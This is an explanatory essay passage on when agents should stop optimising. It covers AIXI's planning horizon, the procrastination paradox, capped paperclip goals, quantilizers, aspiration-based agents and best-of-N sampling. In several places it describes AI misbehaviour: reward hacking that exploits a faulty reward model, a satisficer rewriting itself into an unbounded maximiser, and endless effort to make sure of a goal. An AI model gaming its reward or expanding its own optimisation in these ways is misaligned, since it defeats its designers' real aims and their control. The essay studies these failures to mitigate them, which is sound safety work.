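Artinger and colleagues argue that whether satisficing is rational depends on what the chooser knows. Under *risk*, she knows all the options, all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Optimising is then the standard, and satisficing can at best match it. Under *uncertainty*, she can't list everything that might happen. In an *intractable* problem, such as chess, she knows the options but nobody can compute which is best. Under uncertainty and in intractable problems, a simple rule can beat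 a complicated one.

Their explanation is that a prediction can go wrong in two ways. *Bias* is the error from using a rule that doesn't match how the world works. *Variance* is the error from estimating the rule's settings from a limited sample, since another sample would have given different settings. A complicated rule may have less bias, but having more settings to estimate can increase its variance. Managers often use a simple rule, for example, assuming that customers who haven't bought anything for a certain time won't return. In tests on 60 data sets, rules like this predicted future events better than statistical methods that used much more information.

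The evidence for simple methods has limits. Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann compared simple and complex methods on 63 data sets and found that the simple ones lost their advantage as the samples grew. Much of the evidence also comes from predicting outcomes rather than deciding when to stop looking. None of it supports genuine satisficing, because someone who names a number of good days has nothing to estimate.

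The argument does apply to a searcher who has to guess how common great finds are. Suppose the tail exponent is 2, each look costs 0.01, and she estimates the exponent at 1.5 from the options she has seen. She calculates a reservation value of 40,000. Holding out for that would take 1.6 billion looks on average and cost 16 million, for something worth about 80,000. Someone who took the first option above 20, without estimating anything, would finish after about 400 looks with about 36 left after costs, compared with the 100 she could have had with the right exponent.

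## Machines told to maximise

A person with no best option usually stops somewhere, if only because she gets tired or bored, but a machine told to maximise stops only if something in its instructions makes it stop. Researchers on artificial agents have therefore had to spell out what people mostly leave to common sense, such as how far ahead to plan and how much certainty is enough.

### The agent that never takes its holiday

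The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximises its expected total reward in an environment it has to learn about as it goes. No computer could run it exactly. Using the model requires choosing a *horizon*, the last moment whose rewards the agent counts. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the model, calls this its only significant arbitrary choice. A short example in the paper, headed "Immortal agents are lazy", shows what can go wrong without a horizon.

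An agent that works s days in a row earns s² days off. A day off is worth 1 and a day of work is worth 0. If the agent will run for 110 days, its best plan is to work for ten and then rest for a hundred. Shorter stints are less efficient. Repeatedly working for two days and then resting for four would give it only two days off in every three. An agent that will run for 10,100 days should work for the first hundred, and one that will run for about a million days should work for the first thousand.

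Without a horizon, the agent takes whichever action is best for every long enough lifetime. On the first day, it works. After ten days of work it works again, because an eleventh day of work is part of the best plan for a lifetime of 132 days or longer. The same holds every day, so the agent never rests and its total reward is 0, the worst possible. Hutter had noted this failure for infinite lifetimes in an earlier paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*.

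The example has the same discontinuity at infinity as the wine. But here the agent could have done very well without ever stopping for good. It could work one day and rest one, work two and rest four, work three and rest nine, and so on. After a hundred rounds it would have worked 5,050 days and rested 338,350, and the share of days off would keep rising towards 100 per cent. The agent misses this plan because it derives each day's action from plans for finite lifetimes, and the limit of those plans is to work forever.

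The simplest repair is to fix a lifetime. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* considers whether any very large, easily described number would do, and gives 2 to the power 2¹⁶ as an example. With that lifetime, the agent in the holiday example would work for a number of days with 9,865 digits before its first day off, so a finite horizon can still be far too long. Discounting also sets an effective horizon of roughly 1/(1 − discount factor) steps, but someone still has to choose the factor.

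Another repair lets the horizon grow with the agent's age, so that an agent that has run for k days plans for the next k. The paper notes that people seem to plan in a similar way, since someone aged k rarely plans for more than the next k years. This agent takes its holiday almost at once, because after k days of work it has earned k² days off, which already fill the period it is planning for. The paper still describes limiting an agent's foresight from the start as uncomfortable in theory, and leaves open whether the choice of horizon is a minor detail or a central problem.

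### The button that never gets pressed

An agent can also postpone a task forever when delay brings no gain at all. Eliezer Yudkowsky described the case in a 2013 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, and called it the *procrastination paradox*. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, give a version in which a machine has the goal that a certain button gets pressed, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, in which case it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. It reasons as follows:

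1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next step, I will either press it or have found a proof that it will get pressed later anyway.
3. Whatever I prove is true.
4. So the button will get pressed in either case, and I needn't press it now.

The machine waits. At the next step it goes through the same argument and waits again, so the button never gets pressed.

Unlike the owner of the wine, who had no best day to drink it, this machine has many best plans. Pressing the button is worth 1 whether the machine does it now or in a thousand steps, and only never pressing it is worth 0. The machine goes wrong because step 3 gives it a false belief about its later versions.

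A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 shows why step 3 is a problem. If a formal proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true", then it can already prove X. A system that can prove that if-then statement for every X can therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. A machine that relies on such a system can prove that waiting is safe, whether or not it is.

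Fallenstein and Soares study machines that depart from a fallback action only when they have a formal proof that the alternative does at least as well. Here the fallback is to press the button and the alternative is to wait. If the machine uses standard set theory, which can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, it has no proof that waiting is safe, so it presses the button. But the same restriction stops it from approving an obviously harmless rewrite of its own program, because it can't show that the new version's proofs are reliable. Fallenstein and Soares call this the Löbian obstacle. A repair has to let the machine rely on its successors' proofs enough to improve itself, but not so much that it keeps leaving the button for them to press.

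One repair is to have each successor use a weaker theory than the machine that built it. Let T₀ be standard set theory, let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. A machine that uses T₇ can trust a successor that uses T₆, which can trust one that uses T₅, and so on down to T₀. A version that uses T₀ can't justify waiting, so the machine can put off pressing the button at most seven times. But it can also rewrite itself only seven times, which Fallenstein and Soares find unsatisfactory.

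The countdown can also start from infinity, with a system that trusts every system in the list T₀, T₁, T₂, and so on. The machine's first successor then has to use one particular system from the list, say T₁₀₀₀, which leaves it a thousand more rewrites. The button is sure to get pressed eventually. But T₁₀₀₁ would have allowed one more rewrite, and the same is true of the next system after any choice, so choosing a system is like naming a number of good days.

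Fallenstein had found another repair in 2013, an infinite sequence of systems that prove only true things. Each system accepts the next one's proofs, but only of claims that something checkable holds at every step, such as "the machine hasn't destroyed the world by step n, for every n". If such a claim is false, it fails at some particular step. The restriction excludes "someone will press the button eventually", because no finite number of steps without a press can refute it. The machine can therefore approve an unlimited number of rewrites, but it can't justify endless delay in the same way.

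Discounting extends this trust to comparisons of total reward. If rewards have an upper limit and the machine discounts later ones, the most it can earn after step n shrinks towards zero as n grows. The machine can then break down "this plan earns at least as much as the fallback" into separate claims, one for each n, that it can check by calculation. Fallenstein and Soares still regard the problem as open.

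They also admit that real machines won't choose every action by formal proof. But the informal argument assumes only that a machine trusts its successors' reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it allows almost the same paradox.

### Asking for ten paperclips

Capping a machine's goal looks like an easy way to avoid endless improvement. Suppose the goal is worth 1 if the machine has at least ten paperclips and 0 otherwise. An eleventh paperclip then adds nothing.

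However, the machine can't be certain that it has ten. It may have miscounted, or its camera may be faulty. Suppose each recount halves the remaining chance of a mistake. After n recounts the machine's chance of success, by its own estimate, is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is one of the scales we used for good days. Each recount raises that chance a little, so the plans "recount once", "recount twice" and so on form an endless improving sequence. The cap limits the number of paperclips but not the effort spent making sure of them. Spare paperclips, or a guard on the warehouse, could also raise the chance a little.

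A fixed penalty for each recount would end the sequence, as the one-cent charge ended the series of upgrades, but the designers have to include that penalty in the goal. A machine whose only goal is to have ten paperclips has no reason to consider the electricity it uses.

A satisficing machine seems at first to avoid the problem. In the forum post *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), Stuart Armstrong imagines one that values each paperclip equally and accepts any plan with an expected value of at least nine paperclips. Once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, the expected value is nine, so it stops making and counting them.

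The post's objection is that such a machine, if it can rewrite its own program, may turn itself into a maximiser with the same measure of value. A maximiser that works as intended will do at least as well on that measure as the satisficer would have done, so if the satisficer could have reached nine, the maximiser will too. The satisficer's standard therefore allows the change. It sets a minimum for expected value but no maximum, so it accepts a plan that turns the planet into paperclips as readily as one that makes ten and stops.

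This argument shows only that the machine has no reason not to become a maximiser, not that it has a reason to become one, so the title slightly overstates the result. What the machine does depends on how it searches for plans. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, and running a factory for an hour is enough, it may never consider rewriting itself. If its standard is very demanding, few ordinary plans will meet it, and building a maximiser may be the easiest acceptable plan to find.

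### Drawing from the best hundredth

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a machine whose standard depends on how unusual an action is. She called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes it as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. It needs a fraction q and a *reference distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some ordinary way of behaving. The machine ranks the actions by expected value and works down from the best until their combined reference probability reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, only enough of its probability is counted to reach q. The machine then draws one of these actions at random, in proportion to the probability counted for each.

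Suppose each action is naming a positive whole number, larger numbers are better, and the reference distribution gives n the probability 1/2ⁿ. Let q be 0.01. The numbers from 8 upwards have a combined probability of 1/128, or about 0.0078, so they all fit within q. The number 7 also has a probability of 1/128, but only the remaining 0.0022 of it fits. Dividing the included probabilities by 0.01 gives the quantilizer's probabilities.

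| Number named | Reference probability | Quantilizer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | 0.984 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.0039 | 0.391 |
| 9 | 0.0020 | 0.195 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.098 |
| 11 or more | 0.0010 | 0.098 |

The quantilizer's choice averages about 8.6, compared with 2 for the reference distribution. It gives a definite answer where a maximiser has none, because it doesn't need to find the best option on the list.

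A quantilizer also limits harm that the machine's measure of value leaves out. Let D(a) be the reference probability of an action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's probability of choosing it, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does.

1. An action that fits completely has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action that fits in part has a smaller probability than that, and an action that doesn't fit has none. So Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q.
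2. The quantilizer's expected harm is the sum of Q(a) × c(a) over all the actions.
3. Since no c(a) is negative, this sum is at most the sum of D(a) × c(a), divided by q.
4. The sum of D(a) × c(a) is the expected harm of the reference behaviour, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most a hundred times that of the reference behaviour, whatever the harm turns out to be. The expected harm can reach this bound. If only naming 11 or more does harm, the reference behaviour does harm about once in 1,024 times, and the quantilizer does harm exactly a hundred times as often.

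Taylor also showed that no other method achieves a higher expected value while offering the same protection. To keep expected harm within a hundred times the reference level for every possible kind of harm, a method can't make any action more than a hundred times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, since that action might be the only harmful one. Within that limit, a method gets the highest expected value by making actions as likely as allowed, starting with the best, until the probabilities add up to 1, as the quantilizer does.

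There is still no obvious place to stop when choosing q. In the example, halving q raises every number the quantilizer might name by exactly one and doubles the harm the guarantee allows. If only the numbers mattered, designers could keep shrinking q forever. They stop because of what else might go wrong, and they can use the guarantee to work out how much more harm a smaller q would risk.

### Where the reference distribution comes from

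The endless list of days had no usual number to help judge whether a given number was good enough. A quantilizer takes its standard from outside the list, in the form of a reference distribution over actions. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human would be to take them. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) derives the reference distribution from recordings of people doing the task.

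This helps with Armstrong's objection, because people rarely respond to an order for paperclips by building a maximiser. If the reference probability of doing so is one in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 builds one at most once in 10,000 attempts. The protection depends on the reference behaviour being safe, though. If people cause a disaster once in a thousand attempts, the same quantilizer might cause one once in ten.

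The proof also assumes that everything the machine's measure leaves out is harmful. Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1 and the other half a hidden harm of 1. The reference behaviour then does no harm on balance. But if the harmful half scores higher on the machine's measure, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always picks from that half and causes a harm of 1 every time. Carey shows that quantilizers have no guarantee if hidden benefits and hidden harms can both be unlimited. Imitating people then gives the best guarantee.

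Repeated choices weaken the guarantee further. If a machine makes a separate draw with q = 0.1 on each of ten days, it can make a particular ten-day sequence of actions ten billion times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. This does not matter if each day does its own separate damage, because the damage on each day is still at most ten times the usual amount. It is dangerous if, say, a stock market crashes only when the machine sells heavily on all ten days. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to repeated decisions by assuming, roughly, that each decision does its own separate damage. The machine could instead make one draw from the distribution of ten-day plans, which keeps the factor at ten but requires a model of how people behave over ten days.

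In Carey's experiments, quantilizers played three simulated games in which the machine's measure differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot got credit for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximise that credit leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on the real aim in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only with q = 0.01. In pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The results may differ from the theory partly because the quantilizers had only samples of human play and could only approximate the right probabilities. How to train a quantilizer in practice remains an open problem, according to a reply to readers on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

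### Aiming for a range

Armstrong's satisficer had a minimum but no maximum. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, study machines whose goal can have both, which they call *aspiration-based*. The user gives the machine several quantities to track and a set of acceptable expected totals. Their example is an order to buy ten pieces of fruit, either oranges or apples, for at most one euro each. The machine doesn't combine the quantities into a single score, and it has no reason to push any of them as high as possible.

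The method first uses a few reference policies, one more than the number of quantities, to work out what the machine can achieve from each situation. The machine then adjusts its target as events unfold so that the target always remains achievable. Suppose it should make 10 paperclips on average, halfway between the 4 and 16 that its two reference policies would make on average. After the first step, the policies' expected totals are equally likely to be 8 and 20 or 0 and 12. The machine again aims halfway, at 14 or 6, which still average 10. When it has a choice of actions, it can pick at random between one that tends to overshoot the target and one that tends to undershoot it, with probabilities that balance them out.

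Dima and colleagues prove that if the reference policies can reach some acceptable total, the machine's expected totals will be acceptable too. A goal of making between nine and eleven paperclips on average rules out becoming a paperclip maximiser, which would make far too many. It also gives the machine no reason to keep recounting, because a recount doesn't change how many paperclips it has made.

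The proof covers only averages. A coin toss between no paperclips and twenty meets an aim of ten, although it never produces ten. Usually many courses of action meet the same aim, and some of them may be reckless, so Dima and colleagues choose among them using rules of thumb that favour cautious actions. The proof doesn't cover these rules. The method also assumes that the machine has an accurate model of its environment, and that the environment has finitely many states and never returns to an earlier one. Every task in such an environment must end, so the case of an agent that could wait forever never arises.

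### Searching for the highest score

Systems that use language models, which are programs that generate text, often maximise in a much simpler way. The system uses the model to generate N answers to the same question, then returns the one scored highest by a *reward model*, a second program trained to predict which answers people would prefer. Researchers call this *best-of-N sampling*.

If the score ranks all answers correctly, a larger N can only help on average. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate score is always optimal for best-of-N, although it can do worse than a less accurate one as a training signal. If producing answers took no resources, there would be no best N, because a larger one would always do better on average. Since each answer does take resources, there would be a limit, as there was for someone searching for a flat.

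Real scores have faults. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that a larger N makes a strong answer more likely but can also make it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's errors. Researchers call this exploitation *reward hacking*. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) examines how far an imperfect reward model limits such methods, and whether a better algorithm could keep improving quality as computation grows.

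In a simple model, searching through more answers can first help and then do harm. Suppose the quality of ordinary answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the score measures it exactly, but one answer in a thousand exploits a fault and scores 1 despite being worthless.

| Answers generated | Average score of the winner | Chance that the winner exploits the fault | Average real quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
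| 1 | 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.0% | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 3.1% | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 9.5% | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.9996 | 63% | 0.37 |

The score rises with every row of the table, but the real quality peaks at 31 answers and then collapses. The figures are the same as in the doubling game with a discount factor of 0.999, because each extra answer has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding the fault, just as each toss kept 99.9 per cent of its value.

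Best-of-N is closely related to the quantilizer, with the language model's ordinary answers as the reference distribution and 1/N in place of q. The system can return an answer only if at least one of the N draws produced it, and the chance of that is at most N times the answer's ordinary probability. So best-of-N multiplies expected harm by at most N. In the table, a hundred answers raise the chance of an exploit from 0.1 per cent to 9.5 per cent, just under a hundred times as much. Limiting N therefore gives some of the same protection as limiting q, even when the designers chose N only to save money.

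In this model, stopping at the first answer that reaches a set score does better than generating the best fixed number of answers. If the system generates answers one at a time and takes the first that scores at least 0.956, it stops after about 22 answers on average, and the real quality averages 0.956. It does better because it stops as soon as it has a good answer, so it has fewer chances to find an exploit. A higher standard does worse. At 0.999, half of the answers the system accepts are exploits, and the average quality falls to 0.5.

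Other remedies change how the system uses the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work from 2025 on versions of best-of-N that pursue a high score less aggressively, and work from 2026 on how their performance depends on the number of samples, the accuracy of the reward model and the model that generates the answers. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses pessimism to reduce reward hacking without retraining the reward model. It draws on research into curiosity, in which a learning program gets extra credit for exploring the unfamiliar, but a pessimistic system penalises unfamiliar answers instead. In the simple model, if pessimism caught nine exploits out of ten and left ordinary answers alone, the best N would rise from 31 to about 100 and the average quality from 0.94 to 0.98. Quality would still fall if N rose much further.

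*From Curiosity to Caution* also mentions a method that is provably optimal if the score is close to the truth on average for the model's ordinary answers. Such an average is a weak check on a long search. In the simple model, the score is exactly right for 999 answers in a thousand, and a test on a hundred ordinary answers would miss the fault about nine times out of ten. To choose a good N or a good standard, the designers need to know how often the fault occurs. They can't learn this from the scores, because an exploit scores the same as an excellent answer, so someone has to check the winning answers by other means.
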